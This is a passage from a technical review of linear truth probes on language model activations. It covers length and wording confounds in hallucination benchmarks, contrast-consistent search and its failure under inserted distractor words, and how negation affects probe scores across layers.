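This experiment bears more directly on the size of the score than the audits do. The Llama classifier scored the false answer higher in almost three-quarters of the pairs, so the reversed cues outweighed whatever difference truth made to its scores. The experiment may exaggerate the problem for ordinary truth probes, because it averaged the last layer's activations over all the tokens in an answer, whereas truth probes usually read one token in a middle layer. It also reversed negation, hedging and length together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

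### How length becomes linked to the labels

Word count matters little in TruthfulQA, but it is nearly enough to identify the correct answers in the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with fabricated ones. The fabricated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, and SURFACE6 reaches an AUROC of 0.973. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained linear probes on the activations of three models and reached at least 0.997 on this benchmark. Given how well surface features already do, these scores are little evidence that the probes detect anything besides length. On TruthfulQA, Aiersilan's probes scored between 0.904 and 0.915, well above the 0.715 from surface features, although the two studies used different samples of answers.

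A text audit rules out only the cues it measures. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) used a baseline that compares the words of the fabricated and reference answers. It scored 0.98 on HaluEval but about 0.50 on HaluBench, another hallucination benchmark, so they treated HaluBench as free of wording cues and accepted the probes' score of 0.91 there as genuine. But according to Namjoo and colleagues, HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval, and their six features reach 0.971 on those examples.

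The way researchers label answers can also create a link between an answer's length and whether it is marked wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines the common practice of marking an answer wrong if its word overlap with a reference answer, measured by ROUGE-L, is below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is the city of Paris" is also correct, but it scores only 0.2 and is marked wrong because eight of its nine words are not in the reference. On one set of questions, a detector based on activations had an AUROC of 0.873 with such labels and 0.669 with labels from a language model that judged the meaning.

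Length can also carry real information. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that the length of a model's output predicted whether its answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark. The study marked answers by exact match, so long responses were not penalised. If models write more when a problem is hard for them, length is partly a sign of uncertainty. This argument does not apply to ready-made statements, such as those about cities, because the dataset's designers chose their length.

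How well length predicts hallucination varies even within a single benchmark. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that length alone separates hallucinated responses from the rest with an AUROC of 0.712 for question answering, but 0.482, close to chance, for text written from structured data. The paper's probes did about equally well on both tasks (0.858–0.870 and 0.861–0.880), so their performance does not seem to depend mainly on length.

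### Whether length changes a probe's score

In the datasets of Poulis and colleagues, length is linked to difficulty rather than truth. A follow-up test suggests that length is not the main reason probes do worse on the harder statements. Probes were almost perfect on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Adding a third city lowered the AUROC sharply, to around 0.8, but a fourth and fifth made little further difference. If length were responsible, we would expect each added city to lower it further. The researchers attribute the drop to counting, since a model can check two cities without keeping a count. Arithmetic is further evidence against length as the main reason. Probes separate true from false less well for equations such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." than for sentences joining two facts about cities, even though the equations are shorter.

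These results concern how well probes separate true statements from false ones, not how large the scores are. Poulis and colleagues also put irrelevant sentences such as "Green table running bright." before a statement, to match the length of a prompt that asks whether the statement is correct. Truth directions trained on these prompts differed from those trained on the bare statement, though less than directions trained with the real question did. Extra text can therefore change the direction a probe learns, but the comparison does not isolate length, because the prompts also ended in "Answer:". It also does not show how far the extra text would move a statement's score along a fixed direction.

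*Rift* (2026) does change length almost by itself, but it uses a different measure, which describes how varied the activations are across a prompt's tokens. The study compares prompts that lead a model to answer honestly with longer prompts that lead it to lie. The measure averaged 0.160 for honest prompts and 0.238 for lying ones. Padding the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens until the lengths matched raised their average to 0.179. About a quarter of the original gap therefore came from length, but the AUROC was 1.000 both before and after the padding.

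A more common check measures accuracy separately for short and long texts. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides outputs into four groups by length and finds AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.980 for its detector. This suggests the detector is accurate within each group, but the check can't detect a shift in scores between groups. If every long output scored 2 points higher than it should, the ranking within the group of long outputs would be the same, and so would the AUROC.

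There is thus little controlled evidence on whether length changes a truth probe's score. None of these experiments fixes a truth direction, lengthens a statement without changing its claim, and measures the change in score. Such a test would need several kinds of padding, because any added words could have an effect apart from length.

### Features that are balanced across the labels

Balancing a dataset removes one way for a feature to distort a truth direction, but the feature can still change individual scores, as familiarity did in the Paris and Tiztoutine example. If we combine larger_than and smaller_than, the first number is larger in half of the true statements and half of the false ones, so the order of the numbers no longer predicts the label. "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" could still score well above "Fifty-four is smaller than eighty-one", even though both make the same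 true claim. An audit of the labels wouldn't reveal this difference.

An audit of magnitude would use the text to predict the projection score itself, separately for true and false statements. If word count or the order of the numbers in a comparison predicted much of the variation within each group, we would need more evidence before reading the score as certainty. The model might still be less certain about longer statements, or about comparisons with the numbers in one order. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to change the length or order while keeping the claim the same.

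## Experiments that insert a prominent feature unrelated to truth

A text audit can show that wording predicts the labels, but not how a probe would respond if the wording changed. Several groups have tested this by adding a conspicuous word or opinion to each prompt, chosen at random, regardless of what was true, and checking what their probes detected. Most of these experiments concern contrast-consistent search (CCS). *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS to find a truth direction without labels, and the method is meant to make a probe's outputs behave like probabilities.

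### How CCS works

1. Burns and colleagues take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One of the two texts is true and the other is false. They call this a contrast pair.
2. They run both texts through the language model and record the activation at each text's last token.
3. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. Without this normalisation, the easiest difference to find would be the final word.
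4. They train a linear probe, p = σ(θ · x + b), which gives the "Yes" text a probability p⁺ and the "No" text a probability p⁻. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs.
5. To answer a question, they average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If the result is above 0.5, the answer is "Yes".

The two losses are

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gives every text 0.5 would meet this condition, so the confidence loss requires at least one of the two probabilities to be close to 0. Neither loss determines which side of the boundary is "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both labelings and reported the better accuracy.

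Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. CCS probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so the method can find something that isn't specific to one dataset.

### What the losses do to the size of the scores

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
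|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Among pairs of probabilities that add up to 1, CCS gives the highest loss to 0.5 and 0.5, even though these are the right probabilities for a model that has no idea whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Logistic regression with labels discourages overconfidence because it gives confident wrong answers a high loss. CCS has no labels, so a confident wrong answer gets the same loss as a confident right one.

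The losses also favour long weight vectors. Suppose the two texts of a pair score 1 and −1, which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 and a loss of 0.07. Doubling the weights changes the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12 and lowers the loss to 0.01. If every pair has equal and opposite scores, lengthening the weight vector always lowers the loss, so the size of the scores depends on when training stops. Logistic regression has the same problem when the data are separable, but CCS can have it even if the probe gets half the answers wrong. Burns and colleagues left the calibration of CCS's probabilities to future work.

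Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, recommend that researchers stop treating the outputs as probabilities. They point out that a CCS probe answers "Yes" whenever p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Outputs of 0.51 and 0.49, 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.9 and 0.8 all give the same answer. They trained probes on two parts of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model: the encoder, which reads the input, and the decoder, which produces the answer. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, the encoder probe gave more confident outputs but was right only 52.3% of the time. The decoder probe was right 97.8% of the time, even though its outputs clustered near 0.5.

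If the outputs were calibrated probabilities, these results would be reversed. But the results compare two probes on different activations, so they don't show whether, within the decoder probe, answers further from 0.5 were more reliable than answers close to it.

### Why salience matters to CCS

The confidence loss also affects which direction CCS finds. For weights of a fixed length, probabilities near 0 or 1 require a direction along which the activations are widely spread, so the loss favours salient features. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure of spread. If truth moves activations by ±1 and an unrelated feature independently moves them by ±3 along a perpendicular direction, the variances along the two directions are 1 and 9, and the unrelated feature accounts for 90% of the total.

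Schouten and Bloem (*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, 2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7B with each of the two CCS losses separately. On five datasets where ordinary CCS works well, the consistency loss alone gave average accuracies of 60–70%, while the confidence loss alone gave 81–100%. On movie reviews, the directions found with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine of more than 0.5 with the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance.

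The CCS losses are often unnecessary. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. They subtracted the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each pair, found the first principal component of these differences and classified each pair by which side of zero it fell on. This method had an average accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

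Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why the two methods are so similar. Let X and Y be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Normalisation makes both average zero, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which is what the confidence loss favours. The last term adds to the variance when the two texts in a pair have opposite scores, as the consistency loss requires. PCA therefore favours much the same directions as CCS.

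Burns and colleagues took the success of PCA as evidence that truth is often salient in language models. They also noted a weakness of variance as a measure of salience. Stretching the activations along a direction, and rescaling the next layer to compensate, would make scores along that direction larger without changing the network's behavior.

### Two theorems about the CCS loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the CCS losses don't single out truth. Their first theorem concerns any feature h that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Consider a probe that gives the "Yes" text the value h and the "No" text the value 1 − h. Its losses are

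consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

The averaged output for each question is h, so this probe sorts questions by the number of letters. Its total loss is zero, so a probe for truth cannot achieve a lower loss.

The second theorem shows that any probe with outputs between 0 and 1 can be altered to give any alternative set of answers at exactly the same loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the alternative, both of its probabilities are replaced with 1 minus their value. For example, outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7. The consistency loss is 0.01 before and after. The original confidence loss would change from 0.09 to 0.04, because it is low only when at least one probability is near 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetric version that is also low when a probability is near 1, and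 this version gives 0.04 both times.

Since the theorems show that such probes exist, a low loss is not in itself evidence that a probe has found truth. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems don't show that training would find these probes, or even that they could be linear. A linear probe for the number of letters, for example, would need activations that contain this information in a form that changes sign between "Yes" and "No". Whether CCS finds truth in practice depends on what is prominent in the activations, which has to be tested by experiment.

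### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues first tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on movie reviews. They made two copies of each review, one ending with the claim that its sentiment was "positive" and the other with the claim that it was "negative", so the review determined which claim was true. They added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. They ran each method 50 times from different random starting points.

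The unsupervised methods classified most reviews correctly without the extra words, but adding the words reduced their accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means, which sorts points into clusters, instead separated reviews containing "Banana" from those containing "Shed". The CCS runs split into two groups, and a substantial number of them identified the extra word with 100% accuracy.

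This result is puzzling at first, because CCS looks for something that differs between the two texts in a pair, and both texts end with the same extra word. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the model also represents combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana". For example, the gap between "positive" and "negative" along some direction could be 3 when "Banana" follows and 1 when "Shed" follows.

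| End of the text | Score before normalisation | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| "negative. Banana" | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| "positive. Shed" | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| "negative. Shed" | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The average score is 1 for texts with "positive" and −1 for those with "negative". Subtracting these averages gives the two texts in each pair equal and opposite scores, with the sign depending on which extra word was added. A CCS probe can use this direction to sort the reviews by their extra word and still fully satisfy the consistency condition.

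The results varied with the dataset and the model. When Chinchilla had to identify the topic of a text, the correct answer remained more prominent than the extra word, so PCA and k-means still did well. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, was also less affected by the extra word.

### Alice's opinions and the prompt templates

Farquhar and colleagues next inserted an opinion, since real datasets rarely end every text in "Banana" or "Shed". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on movie reviews and gave her a randomly chosen opinion that the review was positive or negative. It then ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL required several.

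Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the probes detected whether the last word matched the word in Alice's opinion. This explanation fits the results as well as the idea that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs, and it is simpler. Exactly one text in each pair repeats her word, so this feature changes sign within pairs just as truth does.

The third experiment left Alice's view unstated, which ruled out simple word matching. In a few worked examples, Alice assigned the correct topic to each text unless the topic was a company. The prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided the word. Half of the test texts were about companies. For these texts, almost half of the CCS runs gave the answer Alice would give instead of the correct one, although the same runs did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly remained accurate.

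Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments with other models. The random words again had a strong effect, but the effect of Alice's stated opinion was weaker than in the original study, and in Mistral-7B only a few CCS probes tracked her opinion. The researchers could not reproduce the result for her unstated opinion in any of three models, and ordinary CCS stayed accurate in all three. The evidence that CCS confuses truth with a character's unstated opinion is therefore much weaker than the evidence that a prominent word can mislead it.

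In their fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompt templates on TruthfulQA without inserting a rival feature. One template was plain, one added an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and one presented the answers as those of a Professor Smith who had received that instruction. For Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did worst with the plain template. Laurito and colleagues found a similar pattern for Mistral-7B on a set of common claims, where CCS, which uses no labels, averaged 66% with the plain template, 73% with the literal one and 76% with the professor. Logistic regression with labels scored 81% with all three, so the plain template made truth harder to find only when labels weren't used.

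Finally, Farquhar and colleagues found that in every case CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would if their errors were independent. Two methods that are right 90% and 80% of the time, for example, would then agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of questions. Farquhar and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign that the consistency condition has little effect. On its own the result is weak evidence, since two quite different methods could also fail on the same hard questions, but it fits the similar accuracies that Burns and colleagues reported.

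### From a wrong direction to a misleading magnitude

When a CCS probe sorts reviews by the inserted words "Banana" and "Shed" instead of by truth, its scores can be extreme without measuring the model's certainty. A few labelled reviews would be enough to detect this, because the probe's accuracy falls to 50%. The probes whose scores people interpret as confidence are usually accurate, so a large effect on CCS doesn't show that their scores are misleading.

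Logistic regression with labels still worked in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, but they measured its accuracy on its own training data, which is a lenient test in a space with thousands of dimensions. Laurito and colleagues used separate test data, and their logistic regression was still right 94% of the time with the random words and 85% of the time with Alice's stated opinion. So the activations still contained information about truth, although the inserted features were more prominent. Training on labels allowed logistic regression to pick out truth instead of those features.

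Neither study measured whether the inserted words changed the size of the labelled probe's scores. The words might have done so, because a very prominent feature can shift the score even if its direction overlaps only slightly with the probe's. For example, if an added word moves activations by ±3 along a direction whose cosine with the probe direction is 0.2, it shifts the score by ±0.6. If truth contributes ±1, the probe would still classify every statement correctly.

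A probe trained only on ordinary reviews could not have learned to ignore the inserted words. The missing experiment is to train a labelled probe on ordinary reviews, fix its direction, add each word to the same held-out texts, and record how far the scores move, separately for true and false claims.

Normalisation shows more clearly how a direction can be right while its magnitudes are misleading. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that CCS can fail when most of the training questions have the same answer. The arithmetic suggests why. If truth contributes 1 to every true text and −1 to every false one, and 90% of the answers are "Yes", the average is 0.8 for the "Yes" texts and −0.8 for the "No" texts.

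| Correct answer | Scores before normalisation ("Yes" text, "No" text) | Scores after |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (90% of questions) | 1, −1 | 0.2, −0.2 |
| No (10% of questions) | −1, 1 | −1.8, 1.8 |

A probe along this direction would still get every answer right, and the two probabilities in each pair would still add up to 1. But scores for the rarer answer would be nine times as large, even though the model is equally certain of every answer. The variance along the truth direction would also fall from 1 to 0.36, making truth less salient and CCS more likely to find another feature instead.

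Schouten and Bloem found a competing feature in a dataset where nobody had inserted one. COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning, asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of an event. CCS did little better than chance on it. Schouten and Bloem examined the texts with the most extreme scores along the main direction and found that it tracked whether the sentence was pleasant or unpleasant. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the option "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. Someone who took this direction for truth would have mistaken strong sentiment for strong confidence. A second direction, which accounted for less of the contrast, predicted the correct option 70% of the time.

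Truth may not be the most salient feature even in simple data. Schouten and Bloem applied PCA to the differences between paired activations at the full stop in statements about cities. The first principal component classified 51% of the statements correctly, and the second classified 97%.

### A labelled direction that mostly detects the presence of an answer

Labels don't always protect against a prominent feature, because the result also depends on what a researcher compares with the true examples. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) calculated two directions from 50 multiple-choice science questions with known answers. They first scaled all activations to length 1, so that differences in their length couldn't affect the scores. Then they took the activation for each question followed by its correct answer, and subtracted either the activation for the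 question alone (the "standard" direction) or the average activation for its wrong answers (the "contrastive" direction). They averaged these differences over the questions to get each direction. They treated the option with the highest score as the model's choice.

They also used a signal-to-noise ratio to measure how consistent each direction was. The ratio is the length of the average difference divided by the typical variation from question to question.

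| Model | Log-probability of the answer | Standard direction | Contrastive direction | Signal-to-noise, standard | Signal-to-noise, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% | 49.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% | 27.2 | 10.1 |

The percentages are accuracies on new questions, and the first column is for choosing the answer the model gives the highest probability. The standard direction was three to five times as consistent as the contrastive one but far less accurate. Guessing among four options would be right about 25% of the time, so the standard direction was barely better than chance for Llama and Gemma.

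Armstrong and colleagues explain that the standard direction mostly encodes "answer-ness", the change that occurs when any answer follows the question. The algebra supports this, because for each question

correct − none = (average wrong − none) + (correct − average wrong)

The first term on the right is the effect of adding an answer, and the second is the contrastive difference. As an invented example, suppose the first coordinate represents the effect of adding an answer and the second represents correctness. No answer lies at (0, 0), a typical wrong answer at (4, 0) and the correct answer at (4, 1). The standard direction is then (4, 1), along which no answer scores 0, the typical wrong answer 16 and the correct answer 17. Only 1 of the correct answer's 17 points comes from correctness, and a wrong answer at (4.5, 0) would score 18, more than the correct one. Along the contrastive direction,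 (0, 1), the correct answer scores 1 and both wrong answers score 0.

This bears more directly on magnitude than the CCS experiments do, because a feature shared by right and wrong answers adds a large amount to the scores of both. Subtracting the wrong answers removes much of the problem, though not in every case. At a later layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the two directions were almost identical (cosine about 0.99), and the standard one was slightly more accurate (58.0% against 53.2%).

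The accuracies in the table also come only from comparing answers to the same question, so anything that raises the scores of all those answers equally cancels out. When Armstrong and colleagues scored individual question–answer pairs, the contrastive direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability. Its scores can therefore be compared across questions to some extent, but far from reliably.

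### Proposed remedies

One response to the CCS results is to accept that a model has several truth-like features and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this proposal to Burns (2022), in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. They describe it as assuming that such features are few enough for researchers to list them all and identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text on the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs could satisfy the same consistency conditions as truth. They also cite Roger (2023), who constructed several different probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy. A complete list would help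 researchers choose a direction, but they would still need to test separately whether the size of the scores along it measures the model's certainty.

Laurito and colleagues instead try to remove the distracting feature before training. Their method, cluster normalisation, averages the two activations in each pair, sorts these averages into clusters, and normalises the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster. Averaging a pair largely cancels truth, since one text is true and the other false, but keeps features that both texts share, such as "Banana". In the earlier example, the "Banana" pairs would form one cluster, in which the two sets of activations would average 1.5 and −1.5. Subtracting those averages leaves zero, so the extra word no longer produces a usable contrast.

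| Experiment with Mistral-7B | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Common claims, plain template | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The method recovers much of the accuracy lost to the random words. It doesn't help with the plain template, where there is no separate feature to remove. It also makes magnitudes harder to interpret, because it divides the activations in each cluster by their standard deviation. If the clusters happened to be famous and obscure places, this would give both groups the same spread, removing any misleading difference in scale but also any real difference in certainty. Laurito and colleagues use the clusters only in training and score test examples with the ordinary normalisation, so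 this would affect the direction they find more than the scores they report.

Schouten and Bloem address the bias towards high variance. They argue that along a good direction, the scores of the two texts in a pair, X⁺ and X⁻, should roughly cancel out, so that the variance of X⁺ + X⁻ is small compared with the overall variance. Finding such directions is an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation with an exact solution. It gives a ranked list of directions and a number for how strongly each one contrasts the pairs. The method matches CCS where CCS is reliable, and it doesn't depend on a random starting point. For the city statements at the full stop, it reached 99%, compared with 51% for the first principal component.

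If several directions have high values, the dataset contains more than one contrast, as COPA did. The calculation doesn't identify which direction represents truth. It drops the sigmoid and the pressure towards extreme probabilities, but its scores are still distances along a direction and have no built-in connection to certainty.

A more recent variant tests whether a CCS probe's scores stay coherent when a claim is reversed. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) use pairs of safe and harmful statements, such as a stereotype and its denial, and add "Yes" and "No" to each. One measure, the contradiction index, is the product of the probe's two "Yes" outputs plus the product of its two "No" outputs. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.92 after the safe statement and 0.14 after the harmful one, and gives "No" 0.08 and 0.86,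 the index is about 0.20. If it gives "Yes" 0.85 and 0.88, and "No" 0.15 and 0.12, the index is about 0.77, because the probe appears to accept both statements.

The index can reveal a direction that treats opposite claims alike, but it also penalises uncertainty. Four outputs of 0.5 give an index of 0.50, even though they don't contradict each other. Sadiekh and colleagues warn that CCS scores are not probabilities in the classical sense. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" in some statements. The results got worse in models whose activations had separated safe from harmful statements well, which suggests that those probes had responded to the meaning of "not" rather than only to the presence of an extra word.

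## Experiments that negate the statement

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its claim, unlike adding "Banana". "The city of Paris is in Japan" is false and "The city of Paris is not in Japan" is true, and anyone who is sure of one judgment can be equally sure of the other. If a probe's score measured certainty, negating a sentence would flip the sign of its score without changing the magnitude. But negation often changes the magnitude and sometimes does not flip the sign.

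### The failure on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe on LLaMA-30B and trained it on affirmative statements about several topics. They tested it first on affirmative statements about a topic they had left out, then on negated statements about the same topic, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." In a second round, they added the affirmative statements about that topic to the training data, along with negated statements about a different topic. The ranges below cover three late layers.

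| Topic | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Negated, after the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.81–0.83 | 0.37–0.41 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Companies | 0.72–0.77 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.57–0.63 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. An accuracy of 0.37 means the probe tended to call true negated statements false and false ones true. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had probably learned some property that matches truth only in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation".

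They also trained CCS probes on pairs made of a statement and its negation, but these probes were right only 50–57% of the time. In two of the three layers, the probes gave near-certain outputs that depended on the word "not". Their average output was at least 0.97 for affirmative statements and below 0.04 for negated ones, although only about half of each group was true.

### Two directions instead of one

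Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with a second direction. They took statements on six topics, each in an affirmative and a negated version, and approximated the activation at the last token as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the average activation for the statement's topic and polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated). The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does so only for affirmative statements; for negated ones it points the opposite way. Putting in the two values of p gives

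affirmative: a − μ ≈ τ(t_G + t_P)

negated: a − μ ≈ τ(t_G − t_P)

In affirmative statements the two directions always occur together, so a probe trained only on those statements cannot separate them. If t_G contributes 4 to such a probe's score for a true affirmative statement and t_P contributes 3, that statement scores 4 + 3 = 7, while a true negated statement scores 4 − 3 = 1. The table also shows the scores for a larger contribution from t_P, with the sigmoid of each score in brackets.

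| Contributions of t_G and t_P | Affirmative truth | Negated truth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 7 (0.999) | 1 (0.73) |
| 4 and 4 | 8 (0.9997) | 0 (0.50) |
| 4 and 5 | 9 (0.9999) | −1 (0.27) |

Falsehoods get the same scores with the opposite sign. In the first row, the probe classifies every statement correctly, but its scores look like near certainty about affirmative truths and doubt about negated ones. The equation has no term for certainty, so this gap doesn't come from a difference in certainty. The scaling is multiplicative, because negated statements, true or false, lie one-seventh as far from the boundary as affirmative ones. In the second row, the probe can't classify negated statements at all, and in the third it misclassifies all of them.

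The affirmative scores are suspect too, since 3 of the 7 points come from something other than truth in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this other component could be "close association", a feature that reflects the link between "Paris" and "France" whether or not the sentence contains "not". Text probabilities also reflect such links. In LLaMA-2-70B, the log-probability of city statements correlates with their truth at 0.85, but the correlation is −0.63 for negated city statements, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". If t_P reflects association, a fact with more closely associated names could score 9 instead of 7 without the model being more certain of it.

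Bürger and colleagues tested their two directions on topics left out of training. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the AUROC along t_G was close to 1 for both polarities, while along t_P it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found similar pairs of directions in five other models. The two directions accounted for more than 60% of the variance in activations averaged separately over the true and false statements in each dataset, but for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. Most of the variation between individual statements is therefore outside these two directions, and some of it could affect a probe's score.

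Vicidomini found the pattern of the third row in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, while a general direction reached 0.954 on the negated facts. The directions that separate affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. A negative cosine is what the account predicts when t_P is longer than t_G, because

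(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The right-hand side also gives the score of a negated truth along the affirmative direction, so the sign of that score depends only on which of the two vectors is longer.

### How the gap changes from layer to layer

The relative lengths of t_P and t_G change across the model's layers. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark saw the direction from false to true for city statements point opposite to the one for their negations. In later layers the two directions became perpendicular, and eventually they aligned. By the formula above, t_P is longer than t_G at first, then the two are equally long, and then t_G is longer.

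Poulis and colleagues followed this change layer by layer. They used four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and trained a separate logistic-regression probe at each layer for each of nine tasks. The last column of the table gives the share of total variance that lay along each task's own truth direction at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | What a statement requires | Variance along the truth direction |
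|---|---|---|
| F0 | Locating one city | 17.0% |
| F1 | The same, with "not" | 13.6% |
| F2 | Locating two cities, joined by "and" | 29.3% |
| F3 | Counting how many of two cities are in a country | 3.3% |
| F4 | Counting among five cities | 1.1% |
| F5 | Two counts among six cities | 1.1% |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 1.0% |
| A2 | Two operations | 0.7% |
| A3 | Three operations | 0.5% |

Probes for F0 to F3 became almost perfect in early to middle layers, while probes for the other tasks peaked later. On both F2 and F3, probes separated true from false almost perfectly, but truth accounted for nearly nine times as much of the variance in F2 as in F3, so good classification reveals little about salience.

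In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on F0 classified new F0 statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But on the negated statements of F1, they had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance each of Bürger's directions explained.

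| Layer | General direction (t_G) | Polarity-sensitive direction (t_P) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

By layer 16, the general direction was stronger and the other was weakening. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 of a closely related model, so Poulis and colleagues interpret the two-direction pattern as a stage in processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

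These shares give a rough estimate of the scores if the two directions are perpendicular, because the shares are then proportional to the directions' squared lengths. At layer 7, a true affirmative statement would score in proportion to 0.10 + 0.38 = 0.48 along the affirmative direction, and a true negated statement in proportion to 0.10 − 0.38 = −0.28. At layer 12, the true negated statement would score about zero. The probes used logistic regression, so their actual scores would differ. If these scores measured certainty, the model would go from treating "The city of Paris is not in Japan" as false, to being uncertain, to treating it as true, all within a single pass. A simpler explanation is that the early layers have not yet combined "not" with the rest of the sentence.

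*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. The researchers traced the effect of "not" through Gemma 3-12B as it answered questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". The effect first reached words such as "the capital of", mostly in layers 8 to 11, and then the final token, where the model forms its answer, mainly in layers 22 to 25.

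Even in late layers, truth directions do not carry over to every task. At layer 25, the F0 probe did well on F1 and F2 but much worse on F4 and F5. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on F4. A probe trained on A1 averaged 0.96 on F0 to F2.

### The effect of asking for a judgment

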